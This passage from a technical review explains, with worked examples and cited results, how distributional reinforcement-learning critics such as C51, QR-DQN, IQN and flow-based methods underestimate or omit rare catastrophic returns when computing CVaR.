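$$\ell_2(F,G) = \left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - G(z)\big)^2\,dz\right)^{1/2}$$

For a distribution inside the range, the projection finds the closest distribution on the atoms by this measure. They also proved that repeating the Bellman update and the projection for a fixed policy shrinks the largest remaining Cramér distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each time. The critic therefore settles on a single answer, and the question is how far that answer is from the truth. If all true returns lie inside the range, the squared distance is at most $\Delta z/(1-\gamma)$. If a probability of up to $q$ lies outside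 it, by no more than $\delta$, the limit becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\Delta z + 2q^2\delta\right)$$

For the fast route with its true probabilities, $q$ is 0.0001 and $\delta$ is 990, the distance from −10 to −1,000. The term for the lost disaster is $2 \times 0.0001^2 \times 990$, or about 0.00002. The term for the spacing is 0.4, about 20,000 times as large. Because the Cramér distance squares probabilities, it gives even less weight to rare events than the Wasserstein distance.

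This limit is often too loose to guarantee anything. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a spacing of 0.4 it is 40, but the squared Cramér distance between two distributions between −10 and 10 can't exceed 20. Rowland and colleagues use the limit mainly as a guide to design. They conclude that C51 should do much better if its atoms are "densely focused around the true range of returns", and suggest finding that range from knowledge of the problem or by adapting the atoms. But adapting the atoms to the returns seen so far would give the vehicle a range that ends just below 10.

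### Widening the range

The obvious fix is to widen the range to include the disastrous return. If an engineer sets the range from −1,000 to 10 and keeps 51 atoms, the spacing between atoms grows to 1,010/50 = 20.2, so the two highest atoms are 10 and −10.2.

The safe route's certain return of 8 falls between the atoms at −10.2 and 10. The projection puts 90.1% of the probability on 10 and 9.9% on −10.2, which keeps the mean at 8 but makes both the 1% and 5% CVaR −10.2. The projection doesn't distort the fast route's returns, because 10 and −1,000 are both atoms. Even with the true disaster probability, the fast route's 1% CVaR is −0.1. A cautious agent that compares the routes by CVaR would therefore judge the safe route riskier, although its return never varies.

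Within the range, splitting probability between neighbouring atoms never raises the CVaR, because it spreads the distribution without moving its mean, while clipping at the bottom never lowers it. With a fixed number of atoms, the engineer has to trade one error against the other. Keeping the old spacing of 0.4 over the whole new range would take 2,526 atoms.

In longer tasks the spreading builds up, because each bootstrapped target is projected again. One projection can add a variance of up to $\Delta z^2/4$, so over many steps the total can approach $\Delta z^2/(4(1-\gamma^2))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a return that never varies could appear to have a standard deviation of 1.4 on the original atoms and 72 on the wide ones. Bellemare and colleagues saw something like this on Atari, where many of the predicted distributions looked close to normal curves even though the games are deterministic.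 They attributed this to the combination of discounting and fixed atoms.

A wide range also doesn't help with a disaster that has never happened. The critic can represent a return of −1,000, but 5,000 clean trips provide no target there. The low atoms hold only the softmax remainder, which now distorts the critic's estimates much more because those atoms are so far down. In the simple case above, with every trip returning 10, the fast route's 1% CVaR would be about −93 after one pass through the data, −0.1 after ten passes and 9.0 after a hundred. The true value happens to be −0.1, so if training stopped after ten passes, the critic would seem to account for the danger. Continuing to a hundred passes on the same data would remove this apparent accuracy.

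Uneven spacing would make better use of the 51 atoms. The projection doesn't need equal gaps, so the engineer could keep 50 atoms between −10 and 10 and put the last one at −1,000. The critic could then represent both the difference between the two routes and a disaster at roughly its full size. But the engineer would have to know in advance how bad a disaster can be, and the atom at −1,000 would still get no probability from data without disasters.

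### Fixed ranges in 2025 and 2026

People still use C51 with its original 51 atoms from −10 to 10. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for studying how networks lose their ability to learn, trains a C51 agent with these settings on Atari for 10 million steps, keeping at most a million transitions for training. This limit can also remove a disaster from the learned distribution. Once the transition has left the memory, its atom stops appearing in new targets, and training lowers that atom's probability just as it would if the disaster had never been observed.

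In robotics, engineers usually set the range by hand to suit the task. The library *Tonic* (2020) includes a controller with 51 atoms spaced 6 apart between −150 and 150. The returns 8 and 10 would both fall between the atoms at 6 and 12, so if the data contained no disaster, both routes would have a 1% CVaR of 6.

A more recent example is FastTD3, a method for training humanoid robots quickly in simulation. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that a C51 critic helped on most tasks but required them to choose $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$. They report that the two numbers are not especially hard to tune and supply their tuned values with the code. They also suggest normalising the rewards instead, as the earlier method SimbaV2 does. That would remove some of the tuning, but a scale computed from past rewards can't account for a loss that has never occurred.

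Controllers trained this way now run on real robots. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), by much the same team, used C51 critics to train policies for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. A fixed range is reasonable here because the designers wrote the reward function and know roughly how low a return can get. The training data should also contain plenty of falls, since the simulated robots walk over rough ground while the simulator pushes them, in the hardest version every one to three seconds. In the walking tasks, an episode ends when the torso touches the ground, and the robot loses the rewards it would have collected by staying upright. But a fall that broke the robot or hurt somebody would have the same return as any other fall.

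The choice of range can matter a lot even when rare losses are not a concern. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only the range of a C51 critic on a simulated basketball task. The narrowest range gave the best results, and wider ones did noticeably worse. This is only one task, but the result agrees with Rowland and colleagues' advice. An engineer who tunes the range for average performance may well choose one too narrow to include rare losses.

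Some critics use fixed atoms and cross-entropy only to learn a mean, so their probabilities don't show how likely each return is. Bellemare and colleagues tried an early version with just two atoms, one at each end of the range, which beat DQN in three of five games. With atoms at −10 and 10, it would represent a mean of 9.899 as a probability of about 99.5% on 10 and 0.5% on −10. Those probabilities would be the same for a road that returned 9.899 every time, so a CVaR computed from such a critic is meaningless.

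Xue and colleagues' own solution is to replace the atoms with a normal curve, which needs no fixed range. Their critic predicts a curve for each state and action, and their agent uses only the curve's mean to choose actions. Like Morimura's fitted curves, the normal curve has thin tails. Training it can also involve a form of clipping. DSAC-T, the method on which they built their critic, limits each sampled return to within about three typical standard deviations of the predicted mean before using it to update the spread. If the mean is 10 and the typical standard deviation is 1, a return of −1,000 would count as about 7 in that update. Xue and colleagues removed this limit because they found that large batches of data kept training stable without it.

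A quantile critic also avoids a fixed range, by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns that go with them. Seo and colleagues considered one for their humanoid robots but found that it took too much computation with large batches.

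## 2017 to 2018: QR-DQN, IQN and the lowest quantiles

Within months of C51, Dabney and colleagues introduced a quantile critic called QR-DQN. For each action, its network outputs $N$ returns, called locations and written $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, each with probability $1/N$. A location can take any value, so the critic can store returns of 8, 10 and −1,000 exactly, without spreading their probability over neighbouring atoms. If 1% of trips on the fast route ended in disaster, a critic with 200 locations would match the true distribution by putting two locations at −1,000 and the rest at 10.

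The disaster in the running example is a hundred times rarer than that. Whether it gets a location depends on how training assigns them. Dabney and colleagues cut the probabilities from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal slices and train each location to match the quantile in the middle of its slice, at level

$$\hat\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

"Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression", the 2017 paper that introduced QR-DQN, proves that $N$ equally likely returns best fit a return distribution in 1-Wasserstein distance when they are its quantiles at the midpoint levels $(2i-1)/(2N)$, for $i = 1, \dots, N$. In the paper's experiments $N$ was 200, so the two lowest levels were 0.0025 and 0.0075.

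### Why no location settles below the lowest target

To move a location towards its quantile, QR-DQN uses the quantile loss, which comes from a statistical method better known in economics than in machine learning. For a location $\theta$ at level $\tau$ and a training target $y$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\theta) & \text{if } y \ge \theta \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta-y) & \text{if } y < \theta \end{cases}$$

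At $\tau = 0.0025$, a target one unit below the location adds 399 times as much loss as a target one unit above it, so training moves the location down until very few targets remain below it.

The exact stopping point follows from the slope of the average loss. Let $F(\theta)$ be the share of targets below $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ a little costs $1-\tau$ per unit for that share and saves $\tau$ per unit for the others, so the slope is

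$$(1-\tau)F(\theta) - \tau\,(1-F(\theta)) = F(\theta) - \tau$$

As $\theta$ rises, the loss falls while less than a fraction $\tau$ of the targets lie below $\theta$, and grows after that. The loss is therefore smallest at the $\tau$-quantile of the targets. If $\theta$ is below every target, then $F(\theta) = 0$ and the slope of the loss is $-\tau$, so training raises $\theta$ however small $\tau$ is.

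Bootstrapping computes the targets for one state by multiplying the next state's locations by $\gamma$ and adding the reward. Because every state's targets are built this way, back from the end of the trip, no location can settle below the lowest total that the recorded rewards can produce. After 5,000 clean trips on the fast route, all 200 locations settle at 10.

They may take a long time to get there, and in the meantime the critic looks cautious. In the simplest form of the algorithm, which stores the locations in a table, each target changes a location by

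$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\hat\tau_i - \mathbf{1}[y < \theta_i]\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the last term is 1 if the target is below the location and 0 otherwise. Suppose that every location starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and each trip counts as a single step. The lowest location then rises by only 0.00025 per trip and needs 40,000 trips' worth of updates to reach 10. After one pass through the 5,000 clean trips, the two lowest locations are at 1.25 and 3.75, so the 1% CVaR, which is their average, is 2.5. The safe route has the same 1% CVaR at that point, because its lowest locations climb at the same speed. After five passes the fast route is ahead, by about 8.1 to 7.1. As with the softmax remainders in C51, the apparent caution comes from the starting values and wears off with training.

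### What 200 locations can register

Now suppose one of the 5,000 trips did end in disaster. Its frequency in the data is 0.0002, below the lowest level of 0.0025. The slope of the loss for the lowest location is $0.0002 - 0.0025 = -0.0023$ anywhere between −1,000 and 10, so training still pushes that location up to 10. All 200 locations end at 10, and the CVaR is 10 at every level. QR-DQN has no fixed range that would clip the disaster's return, but it leaves the disaster out of the learned distribution entirely, whereas C51 included it as a return of −10.

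Leaving the disaster out is the right decision under the 1-Wasserstein distance. It misplaces a probability of 0.0002 by 1,010, an error of about 0.2. Moving one location to −1,000 would give the disaster a probability of 0.005, 25 times its true probability, and the error would be about 4.8.

The omission also changes the mean, which QR-DQN uses to choose actions in Atari games. If one trip in 500 ended in disaster, the fast route's true mean would be 7.98, just below the safe route's 8. That frequency, 0.002, is still below the lowest quantile level, so the critic estimates the fast route's mean as 10, and even a risk-neutral agent wrongly chooses it. C51 avoids this error if every return falls within its range.

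Once the frequency passes 0.0025, the lowest location drops to −1,000, and the critic's 1% CVaR falls from 10 to −495. The correct value at that frequency is about −243, so the estimate goes from far too high to far too low.

An outcome of frequency $f$ gets a location only if $N > 1/(2f)$. A disaster that happens once in 5,000 trips therefore requires more than 2,500 locations, and one that happens once in 10,000 requires more than 5,000. With just over 5,000 locations, the rarer disaster has a weight of about 0.0002, twice its frequency, and the 1% CVaR is −10.2 instead of the correct −0.1. With exactly 10,000 locations, both the weight and the CVaR are correct. Dabney and colleagues mention that more locations make the critic better at distinguishing low-probability events at both ends of the distribution. They tried 10, 50, 100 and 200 locations on five Atari games and chose 200 based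 on the game scores.

The most successful version of QR-DQN uses the quantile Huber loss. The ordinary quantile loss has a sharp corner where the target equals the location, which Dabney and colleagues suspected might hinder a neural network. The Huber version replaces the corner with a curve. If the gap $u = y - \theta$ is at most $\kappa$ in size, the loss grows with $u^2/2$, and beyond that it grows linearly, with the same weights $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ as the ordinary loss. With $\kappa = 1$, QR-DQN averaged 915% of the human baseline on 57 Atari games, with a median of 211%. With the ordinary loss it reached 881% and 199%, and both versions did better than C51.

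Under the Huber loss, the lowest location does respond to a single disaster in 5,000 trips, but only slightly. Suppose it sits at $10 - d$, with $d$ less than 1. The ordinary trips pull it up with a force proportional to $d$, and the disaster pulls it down with a force that $\kappa$ caps at 1. The two balance when

$$0.0025 \times 0.9998 \times d = 0.9975 \times 0.0002 \times 1$$

which gives $d \approx 0.08$. The lowest location moves from 10 to about 9.92, the next one to about 9.97, and the 1% CVaR is 9.95. The observed frequencies would give −10.2. Because of the cap, the location would also stop at 9.92 if the disaster had cost a million.

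### Small dangers on a long road

The limit of 0.0025 applies at every step of a trip as well as to the total. Suppose the fast route has ten stretches, each with a 0.001 chance of a disaster that brings the return to −1,000. The chance of a disaster somewhere along the route is then almost exactly 1%, and the 1% CVaR is about −995.

A critic with 200 locations, trained on plenty of data with the ordinary quantile loss, still misses the disaster. On the last stretch, the disaster's frequency is below the lowest quantile level, so every location settles at 10 (counting the rewards collected earlier). The target for the stretch before combines a 0.001 chance of disaster there with a next state that the critic already treats as safe, so the critic drops the disaster again. This happens ten times, and at the start the critic still predicts 10 with certainty. If the same critic were trained on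 the totals of whole trips, it would put two locations at −1,000 and get the 1% CVaR nearly right.

In the earlier example of ice and rockfall, a table with exact probabilities used bootstrapping to predict a double accident that had never happened. When a distribution has only a limited number of locations, bootstrapping can also leave out accidents that happened many times.

Dabney and colleagues' convergence proof does not rule this out. They showed that, for a fixed policy, each Bellman update followed by the fit to $N$ locations shrinks the largest gap between two critics' quantile curves by a factor of $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore approach a single answer, but that answer already includes the effect of dropping the disaster at every step. Leaving out the disaster is a large error by the same measure, since the gap at the lowest levels is 1,010.

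### A test with a rare catastrophe

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested this limit directly. In their rare-event chain, an agent chooses between a safe action with a return of about 50 and a risky one with a return of about 60. With a small probability $p$, the risky action instead leads to a return of about −80. In the harder version, two uneventful steps separate the choice from the moment when chance decides the outcome, so the critic has to carry the catastrophe back through bootstrapping. (Each return also has a second component, because their method is meant for agents with several goals at once.)

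Six of the critics they compared are particle critics. Like QR-DQN, these store a fixed number of equally likely returns, but they are trained with other losses. With 128 returns, each has a probability of about 0.0078, more than the catastrophe's 0.005. In the harder version, these critics misjudged the probability of the catastrophe by factors of about 120 to 4,900. The upper figure is close to the worst possible, because the scoring treats an estimate of zero as one in a million, which is 5,000 times too low.

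Haußmann and Kandemir's own critic was wrong by a factor of about 1.2. Besides storing 128 returns, it learns a smooth probability density and can draw any number of samples from it, much as an image generator turns noise into pictures. They used 100,000 samples, enough to contain about 500 catastrophes. With the same number of stored returns, their critic was more accurate than the best particle critic in all 60 comparisons about rare events. When they gave the particle critics 512 returns, which required a comparable amount of computation, their critic was more accurate in 40 of the 60.

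Storing more returns does solve the problem. Haußmann and Kandemir estimate that a particle critic needs about $10/p$ stored returns to locate the catastrophe, which is 2,000 here. With 2,048, the best particle critic estimated the 0.1% CVaR with an error of 0.30, against 6.9 for their own method, which had spread the catastrophe over too wide a range of returns. They also trained a critic with 1,000 quantiles, specifying in advance the weighted sum of the two components on which it would be tested. It matched their method at the 1% CVaR but not at the 0.1% CVaR, which it estimates from a single quantile.

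They also proved a general version of the limit, which holds for any training loss. If $p$ is less than $1/(2M)$, any set of $M$ equally likely returns gives the event a probability of either zero or more than $2p$. For the fast route with 200 locations, the event's probability must be either zero or at least 0.005, which is 50 times the true probability.

A learned density has its own problems when returns take only a few separate values, as on the fast route. Haußmann and Kandemir saw this in a small grid game where an enemy may kill the agent. With an attack probability of 0.02, the probability of death estimated from their density's samples was off by a factor of more than 2,000, while the estimate from their 128 stored returns was within about 16%. Their network could not learn the extremely steep density needed around a return that never varies. Their method therefore uses a rule to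 choose between the samples and the stored returns for each state and action.

The chain tests only how finely a critic can represent probabilities. The critics trained on targets computed from the chain's true probabilities, over 28,800 rounds of updates in the harder version, so the catastrophe kept appearing in those targets. If it had never appeared, the density would have had no target to fit there. In the version for simulated robots, the method also limits returns to a range based on the largest reward so far, divided by $1-\gamma$. With rewards of 4 and 6 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that range is −600 to 600, which doesn't include a return of −1,000.

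### IQN and the levels near zero

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski et al., 2018) replaces the fixed list of levels with a network that takes the level as an input. Given a state and any level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, IQN outputs the return at that level for each action. Averaging its outputs over random levels gives the mean return, and averaging only over levels below $\alpha$ gives the CVaR.

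For each recorded transition, training works as follows:

1. Draw several levels $\tau'$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute the network's predictions at those levels for the next state.
2. Multiply these predictions by $\gamma$ and add the reward to get the targets.
3. Draw a second set of levels $\tau$, and use the quantile Huber loss to move the prediction at each of them towards the targets.

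Eight quantile levels in each set were enough to give IQN most of the long-term benefit on six Atari games. Across all 57 games, IQN's mean score was 1,019% of the human baseline and its median was 218%, compared with 864% and 193% for QR-DQN.

Dabney and colleagues point out that the number of quantiles no longer limits the distribution's accuracy, which now depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. For the lowest levels, however, this replaces a limit that is easy to calculate with one that is hard to see. After 5,000 trips, an engineer can query IQN for the return at a level of one in a million, and the network will output a number even though 5,000 trips are too few to estimate it.

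To see where such a number comes from, we need to look at how $\tau$ enters the network. A simple linear encoding worked poorly in early experiments, so Dabney and colleagues first turn $\tau$ into 64 cosines. They combine these into features

$$\phi_j(\tau) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{63} \cos(\pi i \tau)\, w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ and $b_j$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network multiplies these features by its features for the state, and its remaining layers turn the products into returns.

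The slope of each cosine is $-\pi i \sin(\pi i \tau)$, which is zero at $\tau = 0$. The later layers can magnify a change in the features, but if the features aren't changing there is nothing to magnify. The predicted quantile curve must therefore level off as $\tau$ approaches zero, whatever the data contain. (This follows mathematically from the published architecture and is not an experimental finding.)

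If one trip in 5,000 ended in disaster, the correct curve would be −1,000 up to $\tau = 0.0002$ and 10 above it. Between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 0.0002$, even the fastest of the 64 cosines changes by less than 0.001, and the network would have to turn these tiny changes into a difference of 1,010. With large enough weights it could, but this would barely lower the loss. Averaged over all levels, the ordinary quantile loss is 0.101 for a curve that stays at 10 and only 0.00002 lower for the correct curve.

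That figure is half the squared Cramér distance between the two distributions, and the same relationship holds for any pair. IQN trained with the ordinary quantile loss therefore weights rare events by the square of their probability, as C51's projection does.

If the data contain no disaster, the loss hardly affects the lowest levels at all. In one pass through 5,000 trips with eight levels each, training draws 40,000 levels, and about four of them are below 0.0001. Those four also have little influence. When the curve lies below all the targets, the upward push at level $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau$. Added up over the levels below 0.0001, this comes to a hundred-millionth of the push over the whole range. (Even where the data do reach into the tail, estimates of extreme quantiles vary a lot from one sample to the next.)

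The values at quantile levels near zero are therefore mostly a by-product of fitting the higher levels, which use the same weights. If ordinary trips vary a little, the curve slopes down towards the low levels and flattens out close to the worst recorded trips. It might also dip well below them by accident, and training would correct the dip only very slowly. In either case, the value at a level of one in a million is practically the same as the value at zero, and it comes from the smoothness of the network rather than from evidence about rare trips.

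Dabney and colleagues write that IQN can approximate any distribution of returns if the network is large enough. This is not strictly true at the ends of the distribution, because for a given state and action the output is a continuous function of $\tau$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and such a function always has a lowest value. IQN therefore gives zero probability to any return below that value. The quantiles of a normal distribution, by contrast, fall without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. A larger network can produce a lower minimum, but training would lead to one only if the data favored it.

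### Learned levels and flows

In 2019 Yang and colleagues proposed FQF (short for fully parameterized quantile function), which learns where to place the levels. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into unequal slices, so in principle it could set aside a slice of 0.0002 for the disaster and use a few wide slices for everything else. A second network chooses the boundaries. It adjusts each boundary $\tau_i$ to reduce the 1-Wasserstein error, using the slope

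$$2F^{-1}(\tau_i) - F^{-1}(\hat\tau_{i-1}) - F^{-1}(\hat\tau_i)$$

where $F^{-1}$ is the critic's own quantile curve, and $\hat\tau_{i-1}$ and $\hat\tau_i$ are the midpoints of the slices on either side.

If the curve is 10 everywhere, this slope is zero and the boundaries don't move. The slope can also be zero when the curve includes the disaster. With 32 equal slices at the start, the lowest midpoint is at about 0.016, so if the curve dropped to −1,000 only below 0.0002, the three values in the formula would all be 10 and the slope would still be zero. FQF can represent a drop more precisely if it is wide enough to reach one of these points, but its training rule doesn't move the boundaries toward narrower drops.

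The newest critics, which are flow-based, start from a random number and move it in small steps until it becomes a sample of the return, rather than storing a list of returns or a single quantile curve. At each step, a trained network sets the velocity based on the number's current position. The usual training method pairs random starting numbers with random targets. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found that this blurs the distribution, because the same starting number has to move towards a low return in one update and a high one in the next. Their method, FlowIQN, sorts both sets before pairing them, so that low numbers are always paired with low returns.

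The experiments compared FlowIQN with IQN, C51 and an identical flow without the sorting. The table gives the results, with 32 steps for both flows. In the second task, the agent had to pick the action with the better 90th percentile. In the third, it had to decide when to replace a machine, aiming to maximise the 10% CVaR.

| Critic | Error on returns with two peaks (2-Wasserstein) | Correct choices by 90th percentile | 10% CVaR achieved |
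|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 0.23 | 100% | −18.50 |
| IQN | 0.17 | 100% | −18.50 |
| FlowIQN | 0.65 | 100% | −18.55 |
| Flow without sorting | 1.50 | 57% | −20.08 |

The last column shows how well the resulting policies performed, not how accurately the critics predicted the tail. C51 and IQN both led to the best policy, so the older critics can support cautious decisions when the tail is in the data. The data included the tail at the 10% level because Groom and colleagues drew fresh targets from the simulated problem throughout training, and one sample in ten belongs to the worst 10%. The fast route's disaster would appear in only one sample in 10,000.

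FlowIQN also has a weakness when chance affects what happens next, as Groom and colleagues explain. Sorting needs several targets from the whole target distribution, but a recorded transition contains only one reward and one next state. The critic then learns an average over the recorded outcomes at each level, which understates the spread. At the mountain pass, for instance, every recorded trip has one outcome, either 6 or −1,004. With one disaster in 5,000 trips, the average at every level is about 5.8, so the critic would predict about 9.8 from the start with near certainty. Its 1% CVaR would also be 9.8. The disaster would lower the mean by the right amount and otherwise leave no trace. (Their benchmarks for learning from recorded data have no such randomness, and where several next states can be sampled for the same action, the problem disappears.)

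Tests of accuracy can favour critics that leave out rare disasters. In another comparison, Groom and colleagues trained critics to predict the returns of a fixed policy for a simulated robot arm. They measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between each prediction and the returns of 200 actual runs, in each of 1,578 situations. C51 had the smallest typical error, 12.2, followed by IQN with 16.7 and FlowIQN with 18.6, while Value Flows, an earlier flow-based critic, had 54.2. If the fast route were one of these situations, the 200 runs would contain no disaster 98% of the time. In those cases, a critic that correctly gave the disaster a probability of 0.0001 would receive an error of 10.1, while one that predicted 10 with certainty would receive an error of zero.

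## From 2018: CVaR computed from a learned critic

C51 and QR-DQN learned whole return distributions but chose actions in Atari games by the mean. With IQN, Dabney and colleagues chose actions by CVaR, the mean of the distribution's lower tail. Other researchers have since built critics for safety costs and applied a version of the idea to training language models. Agents that use CVaR can avoid bad outcomes that occur often enough in training. But if a disaster is missing from the data, replacing the mean with CVaR increases the critic's error, and a more cautious CVaR level increases it further.

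### Cautious agents in games and simulators

To maximise the 10% CVaR instead of the mean, an IQN agent averages its predictions at 32 random quantile levels between 0 and 0.1, rather than between 0 and 1.

Dabney and colleagues tried this on six Atari games, along with a gentler weighting that still gives the higher levels a little influence. Both cautious agents scored much better than the ordinary one in Asterix and Assault, but the CVaR agent scored somewhat worse in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The researchers leave open why caution raised scores, though one explanation they offer is that it keeps the agent alive longer, which earns more reward in many games. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether the worst playthroughs improved.

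Random levels are also a poor way to look for something rare. Suppose IQN had somehow learned the fast route's quantile curve perfectly. For the 1% CVaR, the agent draws 32 levels between 0 and 0.01, and each has a 1% chance of landing below 0.0001, where the disaster is. About 72% of the time none of them does. The agent then rates the fast route at 10 and takes it, although the true CVaR is −0.1. (Drawing thousands of levels would fix this, provided that the curve was right.)

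In robotics, engineers often keep safety separate from the reward. The agent collects rewards for doing its job and costs for doing something dangerous, and it has to keep the costs below a limit. A higher cost is worse, so the CVaR of a cost is the average over its highest values. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) argue that a limit on the average cost is too weak for safety. In their example, an agent makes two moves, and its average total cost may not exceed 1.95. If it chooses a move with a cost of 1 nine times out of ten, its average total is 1.8, which is allowed, but its total exceeds 1.95 in 81% of episodes.

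Their remedy is a critic that predicts the mean $Q_c$ and the variance $V_c$ of the total future cost. Treating the distribution as a normal curve gives the CVaR directly:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q_c + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c}$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor multiplying the standard deviation is about 1.75 at the 10% level and 2.67 at the 1% level.

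Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in a simulator where a small robot drives to a goal past a hazardous area. Each step inside the area adds 1 to the episode's cost, which was limited to 15. They compared WCSAC with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that ignores the cost, and with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average cost. The table shows the results of 300 test runs per method.

| Agent | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | Average return |
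|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its average cost just under the limit, but about 99% of the total came from 30 of the 300 runs. WCSAC at the 10% level brought the worst tenth of runs under the limit too, but its return was lower. Each method had only three training runs, but results like this make people want a distributional critic. The hazard also occurred routinely during the three million steps of training.

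A normal curve is a crude model of a rare disaster even when its mean and variance are right. The fast route has a mean return of 9.899 and a standard deviation of about 10.1, so the formula, with the sign reversed for returns, gives a 1% CVaR of −17, which is too pessimistic because the true value is −0.1. At the 0.01% level, the formula gives −30, but the true value is −1,000. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, warn that underestimating the tail this way can lead the agent to an unsafe policy. They replaced the normal curve with an IQN critic and estimated CVaR by averaging its predicted costs at random levels between $1-\alpha$ and 1. In a harder simulated task, this method kept costs lower than every other method they compared.

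Neither critic can account for a disaster that is missing from the data. WCSAC multiplies the estimated CVaR of the cost by a safety weight and subtracts the result from the expected return. It raises the weight while the estimate is over the limit and lowers it while the estimate is under. If the vehicle's records contain no disaster, the estimated cost of the fast route is zero, so the weight keeps falling and the agent also becomes less careful about dangers that do appear in the data.

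### Quantile critics for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models already trained to predict text. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In some methods, a critic predicts the answer's eventual score after each token (a word or part of a word). Graders are often wrong, so *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a quantile critic to cope with their errors.

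The critic predicts 200 quantiles at each token, averaged over three separate output layers. Besides the quantile loss, one term pulls the critic's CVaR, the average of the lowest 10% of its predicted quantiles, towards the target's. Another penalises those lowest quantiles if they are more spread out than the target's. A third penalises the upper tail if it is narrower than the target's. A fourth penalises a predicted mean below the target's but not one above it.

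Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and used the majority answer among five attempts as the training label, so some labels were wrong. After training on mathematics, DVPO averaged 39.7% on seven mathematics and science tests, compared with 34.7% for PPO, a standard method with an ordinary critic, and 34.6% for the original model. After training on science, DVPO averaged 39.6% and PPO 37.3%. The gain in dialogue tasks was small, with DVPO scoring 86.8% and the model before this training 86.3%. A more pessimistic variant of PPO, which used the lowest of several predictions as its target, averaged about 36% on the mathematics and science tests and often failed to follow the required format in dialogue.

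DVPO guards against a bad grader rather than a danger like the one on the fast route. It treats very low values mainly as noise, and its policy update uses only the mean of the learned distribution. That is sensible if most of the very low scores are mistakes. But if one of them correctly warns of a harmful answer, the penalty on a spread-out lower tail dampens it too, as the Laplace curve did with falls in Morimura's cliff experiment. DVPO scored best with 200 quantiles. Raising the number to 500 lowered the average score from 39.6% to 37.6%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to fitting noise. Yet a quantile critic needs more than 500 locations to register an outcome that happens once in 1,000 times.

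### Caution at each step and over a whole episode

IQN's cautious agent picks the action with the best CVaR in each state it reaches. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proved that this does not in general lead to the policy with the best CVaR over the whole episode, even if the best policy needs no memory of earlier rewards. This fault is separate from the disaster missing from the learned distribution, and would remain even if the critic's probabilities were exact.

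*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an agent makes two choices in a row to maximize its 10% CVaR. Each time, it can accept a sure loss of 5 or take a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1.

At the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all losses of 10, so the agent prefers the sure loss of 5. At the first choice it expects to lose 5 later whatever happens. Gambling now has a CVaR of −15 and the sure loss −10, so it takes the sure loss again and ends with −10. Had it gambled both times, it would have lost both gambles in only 1% of episodes. The worst 10% would then consist of 1% with a total of −20 and 9% with a total of 90, and their average is 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, apparently a slip of the decimal point.)

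Lim and Malik solve this by carrying a threshold through the episode. It starts at the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, and after each step the agent subtracts the reward received and divides by $\gamma$. It then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. In the example, the threshold starts at 90 and rises to 100 after a first loss of 10. The sure loss would fall short of 100 by 105 and the gamble by 11 on average, so the agent gambles again.

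They tested the method on deciding when to exercise stock options. The agents learned from share prices up to 2015, and the new method had a better CVaR than step-by-step caution on prices from 2016 to 2019. In Asterix, one of the two games where caution had helped IQN most, their step-by-step agent did worse than an ordinary one on both the mean and the 25% CVaR after 30 million steps. The early Atari results are therefore weak evidence for this kind of caution. It is not yet known whether the new method always converges.

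Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe a common alternative that needs no critic. It runs a policy many times and improves it using only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the runs. This avoids the step-by-step fault, but the worst runs still don't include a catastrophe that was never sampled.

### How large the error is

Luo and Delage write that optimising CVaR "ensures the prevention of catastrophic outcomes". This can be true only if the distribution used to compute CVaR gives the catastrophe some probability.

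Suppose an action returns $L$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and a higher value $g$ otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\alpha$. The worst fraction $\alpha$ then contains all of the disasters and is filled up with returns of $g$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon L + (\alpha - \varepsilon)\,g}{\alpha} = g - \frac{\varepsilon\,(g-L)}{\alpha}$$

A critic that has never seen the disaster puts all its probability on $g$, so its CVaR is $g$. It overstates the true value by

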